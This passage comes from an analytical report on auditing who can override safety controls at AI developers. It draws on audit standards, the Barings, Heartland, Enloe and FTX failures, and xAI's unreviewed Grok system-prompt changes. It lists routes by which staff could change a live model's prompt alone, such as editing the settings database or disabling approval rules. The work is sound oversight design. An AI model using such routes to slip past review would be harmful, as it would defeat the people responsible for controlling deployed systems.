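Tracing back from outcomes can find any override that left a mark, but not an authority that nobody has used. At Larkfield, the engineer on night duty has an account that can change the filters on a live model, though she has never used it for that. Every decision in the log has two independent approvals, and every model in use traces back to one of those decisions, so tracing would not reveal that she could switch off the filters.

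A sample of past decisions can show whether people followed the rule, but not whether they could have broken it, which is what the auditor needs to know. A year without overrides gives some reassurance about the people involved, but little evidence of what would happen if one of them came under pressure, or left and passed the account to somebody else.

The auditor has to examine the powers themselves, as financial auditors already do to some extent. Under AS 2401, their preparation for testing journal entries may include finding out who can start an entry and which approvals it needs. ISA 240 mentions controls over administrators' accounts and shared accounts. It also gives an example of a possible sign of risk, in which an official has sole authority to commit a public body to spending on travel or entertainment and benefits personally.

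ISA 240 doesn't generally treat one person's domination of management in a small company as a failing in itself, and the need for that person's approval may even reduce fraud by employees. But it says such domination makes it easier to override controls. Both points apply to an AI developer with a powerful founder. The founder's insistence on approving everything might stop a careless engineer but leave nobody able to stop the founder.

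### What a manager's signature proves

An auditor who can't find a power to act alone in the records may want to ask managers whether it exists. Financial auditors ask managers such questions, but they have strict rules about how much they can rely on the answers.

Near the end of an audit, managers sign a letter to the auditor. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the edition of ISA 580 issued by the Irish regulator IAASA, requires them to state that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all the relevant information and access that they agreed to give, and recorded all transactions. The auditor needs these statements, but they are not sufficient evidence on their own about anything they cover. Even a reliable letter does not allow the auditor to do less testing.

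Auditors must get written statements from managers, even though these prove little, partly because some facts are hard to establish in any other way. An auditor can't conclude that managers have handed over everything relevant without at least asking them. The value of an investment may depend on whether the company intends to sell it, which only the managers know. IAASA's text adds that people may think harder about a question when they have to answer it in writing, and that a manager's refusal to sign, or changes to the wording, may alert the auditor to a problem.

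Suppose Larkfield's auditor asks the chief executive to sign a statement that no one at the company *can* release a model alone. He returns it reworded to say that no one *has* released a model alone. The new statement may be true, but the change gives the auditor reason to check whether anyone has that power and hasn't used it.

If he signs the original wording, the auditor learns what he is willing to attest to, but he may not know about the night engineer's account. ISA 580 allows managers to qualify their statements as true to the best of their knowledge and belief, so an honest statement can be wrong. Managers may also pass on in good faith what others have told them, as Murati might have done over GPT-4 Turbo. The auditor should therefore ask the people in a position to know, such as the head of infrastructure about accounts on the release system and the general counsel about written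 delegations. Under an Irish addition to the standard, statements critical to the audit should come from the board or its equivalent rather than from managers. This helps only if the directors have a source of information other than the managers.

Signed statements are weakest when the signer is under suspicion. According to ISA 240, asking managers about fraud may provide useful information about fraud by employees, but is unlikely to reveal much about fraud by managers. Auditors should also ask other people, including in-house lawyers and staff who have no part in preparing the accounts, and must investigate if the answers conflict.

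The letter does give auditors some leverage. If the managers refuse to make the basic statements, or the auditor doubts their integrity too much to rely on those statements, the auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts. This can badly hurt a company that needs audited accounts to borrow money or keep its shares listed. An outside assessor of an AI developer can apply similar pressure only if the terms of the work allow it to publish a refusal and somebody important is waiting for the result.

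### No ledger has to balance

Financial auditors can also rely on double-entry bookkeeping, which has no equivalent in AI developers' decision logs. Every transaction appears in at least two accounts, and the two sides must be equal. A manager who invents a sale also has to record a false amount on the other side, perhaps as cash that never arrived or money a customer supposedly still owes. Fraudulent books can balance, but an auditor may find the false amount in that other account.

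The auditor can then check with an outsider who keeps separate records. ISA 240 gives the example of a company that had overstated its cash. When the auditor asked a bank about a subsidiary's supposed account, the bank replied that the account did not exist.

When an executive at Larkfield waives a test, no second account changes and no bank holds a matching record, so the log looks complete even if the waiver is left out. Tracing back from outcomes partly makes up for this, but the auditor has to choose which outcomes to examine, whereas double-entry bookkeeping produces the second entry automatically. Outside records exist for some releases, because customers and partners know when they first used a model, but they rarely exist for internal use.

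The two kinds of audit also have different aims. A financial auditor looks for override because it might make the accounts materially wrong. If a finance director ignores the approval rule but pays the right supplier the right amount, the accounts are still correct. ISA 240 also defines fraud as involving deception, whereas an executive may override a safety control openly, sincerely believing that the model is safe. An audit of authority has to count the override as a finding even if the model turns out to be safe.

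A developer could build a record that works more like a ledger. OpenAI's Control Room already ties research jobs to approved safety cases. If a company's servers likewise blocked any model version without a matching approval, an auditor could compare the list of running models with the list of approvals, as a bookkeeper compares the cash account with the bank statement. A mismatch would mean that somebody had bypassed the software. A match would show that each model had an approval, but not that the approvers were free to refuse.

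## Banks: the Barings internal audit and US examinations of dominant officials

Bank supervisors have to watch for people who approve decisions but don't feel free to refuse, because a bank can fail when its staff follow one person's instructions without question. After a costly failure, a public inquiry or an inspector general often works out who approved what, what earlier auditors had noticed, and what happened to their warnings.

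### Barings: a warning six months before the collapse

Nick Leeson traded futures in Singapore for Barings, a London merchant bank. He also ran the Singapore subsidiary's back office, which confirmed his trades, moved the money and kept the books. Banks normally separate these jobs so that if a trader hides a loss by reporting a false profit, someone who doesn't work for him will notice that the money hasn't arrived. In Singapore, the back-office staff worked for Leeson. He hid his losses in an account numbered 88888, and his unauthorised trading went on for more than two years before anyone detected it, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

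Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in 1994. They did not uncover the losses, but they saw that Leeson controlled both trading and settlement. According to IIA-Australia, a professional body for internal auditors, they told senior managers that this was an excessive concentration of power and created a significant risk that he would override controls. Their August report called for him to stop supervising the accounting immediately, according to The Independent.

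The auditors objected to a power Leeson held. They could establish that he held it by finding out who supervised whom, without having to show that he had done anything wrong.

Managers indicated that the arrangement would end, but they left Leeson in charge of both jobs. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told the House of Commons in July 1995 that Barings had not implemented the recommendation (Hansard, 1995). The Independent reports that high-level meetings from October 1994 on also led to no action. Meanwhile, Leeson avoided executives who wanted explanations and shredded documents about his trading.

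Barings collapsed in February 1995 with derivatives losses of nearly £900 million, according to The Independent's *Barings report avoids central issue*. At the end of 1994 the losses were a little over £200 million, and The Independent judged that the bank could still have survived by closing Leeson's positions. Roughly three-quarters of the losses therefore came in the last two months, after managers had already had the recommendation for more than four months. If they had appointed a new head of settlement in August, that person would have had a good chance of finding account 88888 before Christmas.

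### What the outside auditors and the Bank of England relied on

The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), the official inquiry, also covered the outsiders who were supposed to check on Barings. Coopers & Lybrand audited the bank's London operations, which kept sending money to the Singapore subsidiary at its request. According to Hansard, the inquiry concluded that more thorough tests of Barings' controls would probably have shown that these requests lacked adequate support. Barings advanced £760 million in total, and nobody fully reconciled the payments with clients' orders or the bank's own positions. An auditor could have started with each payment from London and looked for the trade behind it, just as Larkfield's auditor starts with each running model and looks for the approval.

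Coopers had not finished its 1994 audit when Barings collapsed. In January 1995, according to The Independent, it had found a $75 million gap in Singapore that trading losses could not explain. A US investment firm appeared to owe Barings the money, but Singapore's authorities later alleged that the supporting documents were forgeries. Peter Norris, who ran Barings' investment bank, told a colleague on 6 February that the problem was merely operational.

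That colleague was Ron Baker, Barings' head of derivatives trading. According to The Independent, he later told MPs that someone had fraudulently used his name and office to get the auditors in Singapore to clear an invented transaction. This was very probably the same transaction. If Baker was right, the auditors found the gap and then accepted an explanation because it seemed to come from a senior manager. Writing to the US firm at an address they had looked up themselves would have been a much better test.

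The Bank of England formally supervised Barings worldwide, but the regulator with expertise in securities trading, the Securities and Futures Authority, looked only at Barings' business in Britain. The Bank relied on Barings' managers and the Singapore authorities for information about the business in Singapore, and Leeson was sending the Singapore exchange false reports. The Bank's governor, Eddie George, defended the system to MPs by saying that "the arrangements are as good as the people who carry them out", and The Independent reports that they hooted. The inquiry blamed Barings' managers more directly. Lord Eatwell, opening a debate in the House of Lords, cited its finding of "a total management failure" (Hansard).

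### What US examiners look for

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks and examines many of the smaller ones. Its examination manual includes guidance on banks run by a "dominant official", which the chapter *Management* (2025) defines as someone with "material influence over virtually all decisions" about the bank's policies and operations. A family or a group acting together can count as a dominant official, and the person does not need a title or a salary. At an AI developer, the definition would therefore cover a founder who has no role in approving releases but whose casual remark gets a model shipped.

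To decide whether an official is dominant, examiners ask whether that person runs the bank without challenge from the board, sets its policies or strategy, dominates it as chair or main shareholder, or controls what the directors hear. Holding several posts at a small bank does not make someone dominant, though it may be a reason to test more transactions.

The FDIC's *Bank Fraud and Insider Abuse* (2025) lists more specific warning signs. A chief executive may control both the internal and the outside auditors. An insider may forbid employees to talk to examiners, or prevent other officers from making independent decisions. Some insiders insist that different firms audit different departments, hoping nobody will compare the results.

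The tests are mostly simple. Examiners choose from a long list, much of it in FDIC's *Insider Fraud and Abuse* (2021), according to the bank's size and risks:

- They compare the accounts on a random date with those at the end of the quarter, when an insider would have tidied up.
- They check who can edit the bank's ledger and whether anyone reviews those access rights.
- They find out whether staff must take two weeks away from their duties each year while someone else does the work, and whether the bank cuts off their remote access during that time.
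- They read board minutes to see who dominates the discussion, which directors vote against insiders' transactions, and why.
- They ask whether the bank records exceptions to its policies and reports them to the board.
- They check whether the internal auditor is independent and whether managers have acted on earlier findings.

The FDIC tells examiners not to treat having a dominant official as a fault in itself. At a small bank, one person may end up running everything because nobody else has the skills, and removing that person could do more harm than good. Examiners become concerned when a bank with a dominant official also has weak controls, a passive board or a risky strategy. Even at a sound bank, they consider what would happen if the official died or left, and how hard it would be to correct the official's mistakes.

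This position is sensible, but it assumes the examiner can judge the controls separately from the person. A dominant official may have hired the people who operate the controls, and may be able to get them to make an exception. The examiner therefore needs to know whether the controls would work against that official in particular.

### Heartland: two people approved every transfer

Offices of inspector general (OIGs), which audit US agencies from within, review costly bank failures. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) and the FDIC OIG's *In-Depth Review of Enloe State Bank, Cooper, Texas* (2020) show how examiners dealt with dominant officials. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

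| | Heartland, Kansas | Enloe, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators closed it | 28 July 2023 | 31 May 2019 |
| Total assets shortly before | $139 million | $37 million |
| Estimated cost to the insurance fund | $54 million | $21 million |
| Earlier overall ratings | 2 in all four examinations, 2017–2022 | 3 in 2011 and 2012, then 1 or 2 until 2018 |
| Overall rating just before closure | 5 | 5 |
| Examiners first called its head dominant | 2017 | 2018 |

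The FDIC's manual applied to Enloe. The Federal Reserve supervised Heartland under its own manual, but its examiners also used the term "dominant official".

Heartland lent mainly to farmers. Its chief executive, Shan Hanes, had worked there or at its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of the larger shareholders in its parent company, and was a leading figure in a town of 2,000 people. Between 30 May and 7 July 2023 he had staff send ten wire transfers, totalling $47.1 million, to a cryptocurrency account in his own name. The smallest was $1.4 million and the largest $10.3 million. In April 2022 the bank had sent 16 wires, only one of them above $1 million. Hanes stole the money but was probably defrauded himself, because he passed it on to people who appear to have been running an investment scam.

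Heartland limited each sender to $5 million a day and built that limit into its wire system. On 24 June, after seven of the wires had been sent, the board approved a new policy that cut the limit to $3 million. Three of those seven had broken the old limit, and all three later wires broke the new one. The inspector general found that senior employees had bypassed the limits to process the chief executive's requests.

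Staff followed the rule requiring more than one person to complete each transfer. But the people who approved the wires worked for Hanes, and the inspector general concluded that this and his standing in the town made them reluctant to ask questions. One person told the reviewers that when insiders abuse a bank with a dominant official, most of the employees involved say they were following the official's orders.

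Heartland also required staff to report suspected abuse by insiders, whatever the amount. The chief financial officer, who was responsible for those reports, had approved the transfers along with other employees. That officer alerted the Federal Reserve on 21 July and filed a report on 24 July, more than two weeks after the last wire. By then Hanes had asked one of the bank's biggest farm clients for a $12 million loan, and the board had held several tense meetings, according to Bank Director. A court later sentenced Hanes to 293 months in prison. The Justice Department's statement, reproduced in the Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024), gives the number of wires as 11 rather than ten, but the total is the same.

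Obeying the limits would have slowed Hanes but might not have stopped him. At $5 million a day, one sender could have moved the full $47.1 million in ten days. Heartland did not require very large transfers, or exceptions to the limit, to go to the board. Two senior regulators told the reviewers that such rules would have helped. Six of Heartland's nine directors came from outside the bank, so a request to the board would at least have reached people who did not report to Hanes.

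Examiners had called Hanes dominant in 2017 and 2022. At every examination they also judged the bank's controls adequate, citing its separation of duties and two-person approvals, which did exist. The inspector general concluded that the examiners had no reason to expect what followed, and recommended only that the Federal Reserve tell banks and examiners more about cryptocurrency scams. That recommendation seems too narrow, since the staff would probably have been just as reluctant to refuse Hanes if he had wanted the money for something else.

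### Enloe: the president chose what others saw

Enloe had six to eight employees and one office. From about 2009, its president made loans in the names of invented borrowers, or of real customers without their knowledge, and the senior vice president later joined in. They created more than 100 fictitious loans and lost the bank about $16.8 million. They used new loans to make the payments on old ones so that none would appear overdue.

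The bank's written policy required a committee to approve every loan above $30,000. An agreement with regulators in 2011 added a yearly review of every borrower who owed $50,000 or more. In 2013 examiners concluded that the bank was carrying out these reviews. The inspector general's staff later searched the committee's minutes from 2011 to 2013 for the 47 borrowers with loans above $50,000 and could not find 30 of them. The rule did not restrain the president, because the committee could review only the loans that someone brought to it.

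She also kept many of the false loans below $150,000, which she believed was the examiners' cutoff for review. In 2018, when examiners asked for loan data as of 15 March, the bank supplied data from 3 April. That gave her time to move $4.98 million of false loans into an account the examiners weren't checking.

Even so, the examiners' 2018 sample of 19 borrowers included at least four fraudulent loans. After the examiners chose the sample, the bank recorded loans to five of the borrowers as paid off. The president supplied payment slips and wire forms as proof, and the examiners accepted them without tracing where the money had come from. They also didn't look for the loans in the committee's minutes. The FDIC now requires examiners to verify the money used to repay a sample of loans paid off during or just before an examination.

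An auditor of an AI developer could face the same problem. If the auditor asks about a waived test and receives the missing result the next morning, the auditor should check when the test ran and on which model version, using records that the person who granted the waiver cannot edit.

### When examiners should call someone dominant

By 2012 Enloe's president was also its main lender, its IT officer, a director, a shareholder and a member of the loan committee. Examiners did not call her dominant until 2018. The inspector general's staff asked nine people why and got several different answers. Three said she became dominant only when she became the largest shareholder, though the definition did not require that. The guidance at the time referred to "an influential level of control" but did not explain how to recognise it.

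The FDIC then rewrote its definition of a dominant official, but examiners still applied it inconsistently. Pulaski Savings Bank in Chicago failed in January 2025 with at least $20.7 million of customers' deposits missing from its main accounting system. Its chief executive was also its chief financial officer and chief credit officer, and prepared the board's minutes. According to the FDIC OIG's *In-Depth Review of Pulaski Savings Bank* (2026), examiners had warned about the bank's dependence on its chief executive since 2022 but did not believe that the executive had material influence over its operations. Orrick's *FDIC OIG releases report reviewing January failure of Illinois state-chartered bank* (2026) describes another Chicago bank, which failed in January 2026. Examiners identified a dominant official there in April 2025, but the inspector general thought they could have done so in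 2022.

The FDIC accepted that the label would have suited Pulaski's chief executive, but argued that it would not have changed what examiners did, because they were already pressing the bank to depend less on one person. The Heartland case gives this view some support, since examiners applied the label there six years before the failure and it made no evident difference. At Enloe, too, examiners finally called the president dominant in 2018 and noted weak controls and poor audits, but did not then test for fraud. The label seems useful only if it leads to tests that examiners would otherwise skip.

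These reviews are better evidence of how a control can fail than of how often it does. They cannot show how dangerous dominant officials are in general, because inspectors general review banks that failed. In 2004 the FDIC OIG had already attributed the last three failures it had reviewed largely to dominant officials. But Federal Reserve staff told the Heartland reviewers that dominant officials are not uncommon at small banks, and many such banks presumably never get into trouble.

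### Following up a finding

At Barings, managers accepted the auditors' recommendation but did not act on it. Enloe put off an outside audit for years in much the same way.

FDIC examiners noticed in 2012 that no outsider had reviewed Enloe's finances since 2007, and recommended "some external audit coverage at least annually". The president arranged a limited review in 2013, which did not assess whether borrowers could repay their loans, and none in 2014. In 2015 examiners accepted her assurance that another review would take place late that year, but it never did. State examiners raised the matter again in 2016, but the FDIC had no system for tracking the state's recommendations.

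In 2018 the FDIC called for a full audit before the year ended, and the board agreed. The FDIC asked for the report in August, and in October the bank promised to send it "when completed". The FDIC did not ask again until March 2019, and in April the president began another limited review instead of the full audit. Between the end of 2018 and the bank's closure, about $1.08 million left the bank through suspicious transfers and loan payoffs that appeared to benefit the two officers and people connected to them.

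The inspector general pointed out that the FDIC could have asked for the engagement letter, the contract in which an audit firm sets out what it will examine and when. That would have been a better test than asking for the finished report, because the FDIC would have known within a few weeks of the promise whether the bank had hired an auditor.

Follow-up failed in a different way at Heartland. In 2019 examiners required its board to document its yearly review of the wire limits. The board did so, and the examiners checked the documents and closed the matter. Four years later staff sent wires above the limits. The finding concerned only the paperwork for the limits, so correcting it did not show whether staff obeyed them.

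An auditor who finds that one Larkfield executive can approve a release from two accounts should therefore agree on a deadline for removing the second account. The day after the deadline, the auditor should take a new list of permissions directly from the release system and have someone try to approve a dummy release twice. If the executive still has both accounts, the auditor should report this to the directors, because the managers have already had a chance to fix it. It also makes sense to repeat the test a few months later, in case somebody has restored the account.

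It helps to make one person answerable for fixing a problem. Since 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map of how these fit together. With such a map, regulators could have asked one named executive at Barings why Leeson still ran the back office. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is only weak evidence, because the firms were describing themselves to their own regulator.

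Later enforcement suggests that naming someone does not guarantee action. Chartered IIA, the British internal auditors' institute, counted 97 fines by the Financial Conduct Authority between 2021 and 2025 and linked 54% of them directly to internal control failures. In several cases, firms had not dealt with warnings that internal auditors or compliance staff had raised years earlier, though some of that conduct may predate the regime. A map also records formal authority as the firm describes it, so it might omit a founder who holds no post but whom everybody obeys.

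### Testing for deference

Deference is harder to find than a spare account, but the bank cases suggest several ways to look for it.

An auditor can compare how often second approvers refuse the chief executive's requests with how often they refuse everyone else's. Suppose that Larkfield's second approvers send back one in ten requests from other staff but sent back none of the 40 that the chief executive made during the year. If they treated his requests like everyone else's, the chance of this would be 0.9 to the 40th power, or about 1.5%. With only ten requests, the chance would be 35%, and the count would be weak evidence that they treat him differently. The chief executive may also prepare his requests better, so the auditor can read all 40 and look for faults that led the approvers to send back other people's.

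If a founder remarks that a model should ship on Thursday, the auditor has no request to count, but the order of events can still show pressure. If the company told customers on Monday about Thursday's launch, and the two approvers signed on Wednesday, they were under heavy pressure to agree. The auditor can ask each approver separately when they first heard the date, who told them, and what they thought would happen if they refused. These conversations need to be private, and if an executive insists on sitting in, the auditor can report that as a finding.

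The two-week absence can expose work that only one person understands, or a deception that needs constant attention. In 2023, Pulaski's chief executive was unexpectedly away during an examination, and the bank could not produce its board minutes, audit policy or analysis of likely loan losses. At Enloe, where false loans needed new loans to keep them current, an enforced absence might have exposed the fraud, but only if the president and vice president had been away together, since they shared the daily work. At an AI developer, the auditor could see which decisions stall while the founder is away, though a founder who can still phone the staff may lose very little influence.

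A more direct test is to stage an improper request, much as many companies send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With the directors' permission, an executive at Larkfield could ask an engineer to skip the second approval on a dummy release while the auditor watches. This deceives staff, and it needs an executive who will play the part convincingly. But employees who know that such tests happen could also use them as a polite excuse to refuse a real request.

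Finally, the auditor can check what happened to people who refused approval. The FDIC warns its examiners about officials who dominate a bank by threatening to dismiss officers who don't comply. If the last two approvers who blocked a launch at Larkfield both lost their place on the approval rota, then even if the policy promises independence, their successors will have noticed what happened to them.

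## Grok's instructions and FTX's exempt account: authority held in software

At Heartland, the chief executive needed employees to send his wires, and any of them could have refused. A person whose account can change a live system directly can act without anyone's cooperation. This seems to have happened twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At the crypto exchange FTX, an exemption written into the software went unnoticed through two audits.

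### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and it also answers questions on X, Musk's social network. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, written instructions that the company places before every conversation. Changing the prompt needs no retraining and can alter the chatbot's behaviour for all users within minutes, so it is one of the easiest safety-relevant decisions for one person to carry out alone.

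In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed this. According to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025), he said an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out. eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change and Musk was not involved.

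If reviewers missed the change, either they approved it without reading it properly or the software allowed it before they had looked. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes Babuschkin as wishing that the employee had "talked to me or asked for confirmation". This suggests the software did not require approval, since otherwise the employee would have had to ask for it.

The second change came in the early hours of 14 May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. On 15 May xAI said an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," the company wrote, as quoted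 in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. According to IT-Online, it also promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

So at least one person had the effective permission to change Grok's instructions without the formal authority to do so. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* points out that xAI did not disclose who it was or how they did it. "Circumvented" could mean that an administrator switched the review off, an engineer used an emergency account, or a colleague approved the change without reading it. Each of these needs a different fix, so outsiders can't tell whether the promised checks were the right ones.

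xAI already knew from the February change that one employee could alter the prompt alone. Eighty days after Babuschkin's explanation, someone did so again. Either xAI had not fixed the problem, or it had blocked one way of making such a change and left another open.

### The promised checks, and who decides on Grok's safeguards

xAI publishes what it says are Grok's instructions, but outsiders cannot see whether the live model uses the same text. Asking Grok would not settle this, because chatbots sometimes invent answers. Someone would have to compare the published prompt with the one on xAI's servers. Nobody outside the company seems to have done this, or to have tested whether the software now blocks unreviewed changes.

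Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wrote in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that publication could be a positive step or "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". She also called for audit trails, and for companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand after a news story or an executive's decision. Such disclosure would have been useful within days. That same month Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll, and according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI did not clarify whether the 14 May change was responsible.

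In December 2025 and January 2026, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, and its affiliates on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that Grok's system instructions did not adequately restrict sexual content and were too permissive about requests involving minors, according to Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026). If the company meant to use those instructions, even a perfect check on unapproved changes would have made no difference. An auditor would also need to know who chose the instructions.

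Former employees disagree about that. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one said that Musk deliberately pushed for fewer restrictions because he saw safety measures as censorship. Another complaint was that staff survive by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". Devin Kim, an engineer who sued in June 2026, instead blames Jimmy Ba, another co-founder. In SendTech Times's summary of the complaint, Kim alleges that Musk told the company to follow the law and test properly, but that Ba ignored him and misdescribed parts of one model to avoid tests required in the EU.

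Kim claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reports that Kim told New York City Council in October 2026 that the company had also pressured him to bypass safety features. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. But Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Ba led both research and safety until he left in February 2026. An auditor could have objected to Ba holding both roles without deciding whether Kim's allegations were true, much as Barings' auditors objected to Leeson's two jobs.

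Regulators have mostly asked about what Grok produces. In January 2026 a group of state attorneys general asked xAI how it would stop Grok making such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's list of these demands includes none about who inside xAI can change a safeguard. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and the European Commission was still investigating in early December.

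The New York City Council had to subpoena SpaceX to get a witness for its October hearing, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). The company sent a government relations manager, who said she did not know about Kim's dismissal. An examiner who can compel testimony should compel it from the people who run the systems under examination.

### How FTX's code exempted one customer

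FTX opened in May 2019. Its founders, Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, also owned Alameda Research, a firm that traded on the exchange. FTX's customers could borrow against collateral to trade, and the software automatically sold the collateral if it lost too much value. FTX advertised this as protecting each customer from the others' losses.

Alameda traded under different rules. In a complaint against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2023), described three exemptions that Wang and Singh wrote into the code on Bankman-Fried's instructions:

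- Alameda's balance could fall below zero without collateral. The engineers wrote this code in about August 2019 and updated it in May 2020.
- Alameda had an unofficial line of credit, which drew on other customers' deposits. The engineers raised its limit repeatedly, to more than $65 billion.
- From 2020, the software never automatically sold Alameda's collateral.

Only Alameda and a few other accounts that Bankman-Fried controlled could go below zero, and no other customer had the second or third exemption.

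At Bankman-Fried's trial, prosecutors showed the jury an early version of the first exemption, a code change dated 31 July 2019 and titled "OTC trades and transfers to special accounts". According to techyes (2023), it added a switch called "allow_negative" to the database of customer accounts. Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had told him several times to make sure FTX never liquidated Alameda's account. An auditor reading the code's history would have found the name of Singh, the engineer who made the change, but nothing about Bankman-Fried's role.

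The auditor might not have been alarmed by this code. The SEC accepts that Singh and Wang did not originally write it to let Alameda take customers' money. At first, the negative balances recorded debts to FTX in accounts that didn't trade. The exemptions also overlapped, so Alameda might still have been able to withdraw as much as it liked after one was removed.

According to the SEC, Bankman-Fried, Wang, Singh and Caroline Ellison, Alameda's co-chief executive from 2021, knew that Alameda received special treatment. Singh understood by the summer of 2022 that it had taken billions. Investors and customers were not told, and that July Bankman-Fried assured the Wall Street Journal, "There are no parties that have privileged access." He did not tell US lawmakers about the exemption either, according to Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022), which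 carries a Reuters review of the code.

At Bankman-Fried's direction, staff set most of their messages to delete automatically, but the exemptions had to stay in the code for the exchange to apply them. A company's live settings are therefore better evidence than its correspondence of who has special treatment.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

### What FTX's auditors examined

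Prager Metis, a New York accounting firm, audited FTX's accounts for 2019 to 2021 and approved them twice. In its complaint against the firm, the SEC (2024) alleged that its most significant failure was not understanding what Alameda did for FTX. The case did not cover FTX US, a separate exchange for American customers, which another firm, Armanino, audited.

FTX told the auditors that it lent money to Alameda. The auditors recorded this in a single line of a document and accepted that Alameda borrowed on the same terms as any small customer. They reused that document the next year, although Alameda's recorded debt had risen from nothing to $1.2 billion, about 44% of FTX's total assets. They also did not properly test transfers of suspiciously round sums in the account, including two of $400 million.

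The auditors' evidence for the $1.2 billion balance was FTX's explanation that it came from a "treasury management agreement" and a confirmation that Bankman-Fried signed on Alameda's behalf. He dated it 2 April 2022, the day FTX issued its accounts with a clean audit report. Bankman-Fried was also FTX's founder, so the auditors had not confirmed the balance with anyone independent of their client.

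The SEC lists questions that the auditors could have asked based on documents they already had, such as whether Alameda kept customers' cash apart from its own. These questions concern bank accounts, but it would have been just as revealing to ask which customers' balances the software allowed to fall below zero. An engineer could have produced that list in minutes from a column in FTX's database.

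The auditor would have had to watch the engineer, Singh, produce the list of exempt accounts, because a list he had prepared in advance might well have left out Alameda. The SEC alleges that Singh separately gave an auditor false documents about more than $50 million of invented revenue and lied about when the transactions took place.

The auditor would also have needed to know enough to ask. The SEC's *In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026), an order against the partner who led the audits, finds that his team never understood Alameda's unique ability to borrow and so never evaluated it. According to the earlier complaint, he believed customers sent their cash "into the blockchain". Someone auditing an AI developer would have the same problem if they didn't know where the company keeps a system prompt and how it reaches the model.

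Prager Metis agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty over the FTX audits without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2024), so no trial tested the SEC's account. Decker agreed to a two-year suspension, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Hands FTX Auditor Two-Year Suspension Over 'Negligent' Work* (2026). The policy analyst Keller Scholl considers the penalty insubstantial. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he argues that AI auditors who compete for developers' business will likewise do the minimum, quickly and cheaply. If he is right, few auditors will do the slow technical work described below unless somebody requires it.

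### Finding everyone who can change a prompt

Suppose Larkfield has a chatbot with a system prompt. The policy names six editors, and when one of them writes a change, two others must approve it before it goes live. The auditor wants to know whether anyone can change the prompt alone.

She starts by tracing how the prompt reaches the model. Larkfield keeps the approved prompt in a code repository, which records every version of a file. A deployment program copies the prompt to a settings database, and the servers running the model read it from there. Someone could change instructions like Grok's at any of these points, so a review rule in the repository doesn't stop a person from editing the database.

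For each system, the auditor then obtains the effective permissions, a list of every account that can alter the text or the rules protecting it. She exports the list herself using a read-only account, or watches an administrator export it.

The first list will probably look reassuring because it names groups instead of people. The auditor has to open each group, and any groups inside it, until she reaches individuals. She also has to find out who can add members to a group, since those people can add themselves. She has to check administrators separately because they can often change the rules that bind everyone else. Programs have accounts too, and anyone who knows a program's password can do whatever the program can.

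At Larkfield, she finds four sets of people who can act alone, with no overlap between them.

| Who | Number | How one of them could change the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers on the night rota | 14 | Edit the settings database directly |
| Repository administrators | 3 | Switch off the approval rule, make the change, switch the rule back on |
| IT support staff | 2 | Add their own account to the night rota's group |
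| Engineers who know the deployment program's password | 4 | Log in as the program and copy in new text |

Twenty-three people can change the prompt alone, although the policy allows nobody to do so. This doesn't mean that any of them has done anything wrong, and most probably don't know they can.

Larkfield doesn't have to remove every mismatch between the list and the policy. The night engineers need some way to fix a broken prompt, so Larkfield could let them restore an earlier approved version but not write a new one. It could also require a second administrator to agree before anyone switches off the approval rule, and it could change the program's password and stop people from reading the new one. The auditor should also look for the opposite mismatch, where someone has a right on paper but no means of using it, such as an editor whose account no longer works.

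The same comparison would have exposed Alameda's privileged access, because FTX said publicly that nobody had such access while its database listed a few accounts that did.

### Emergency access

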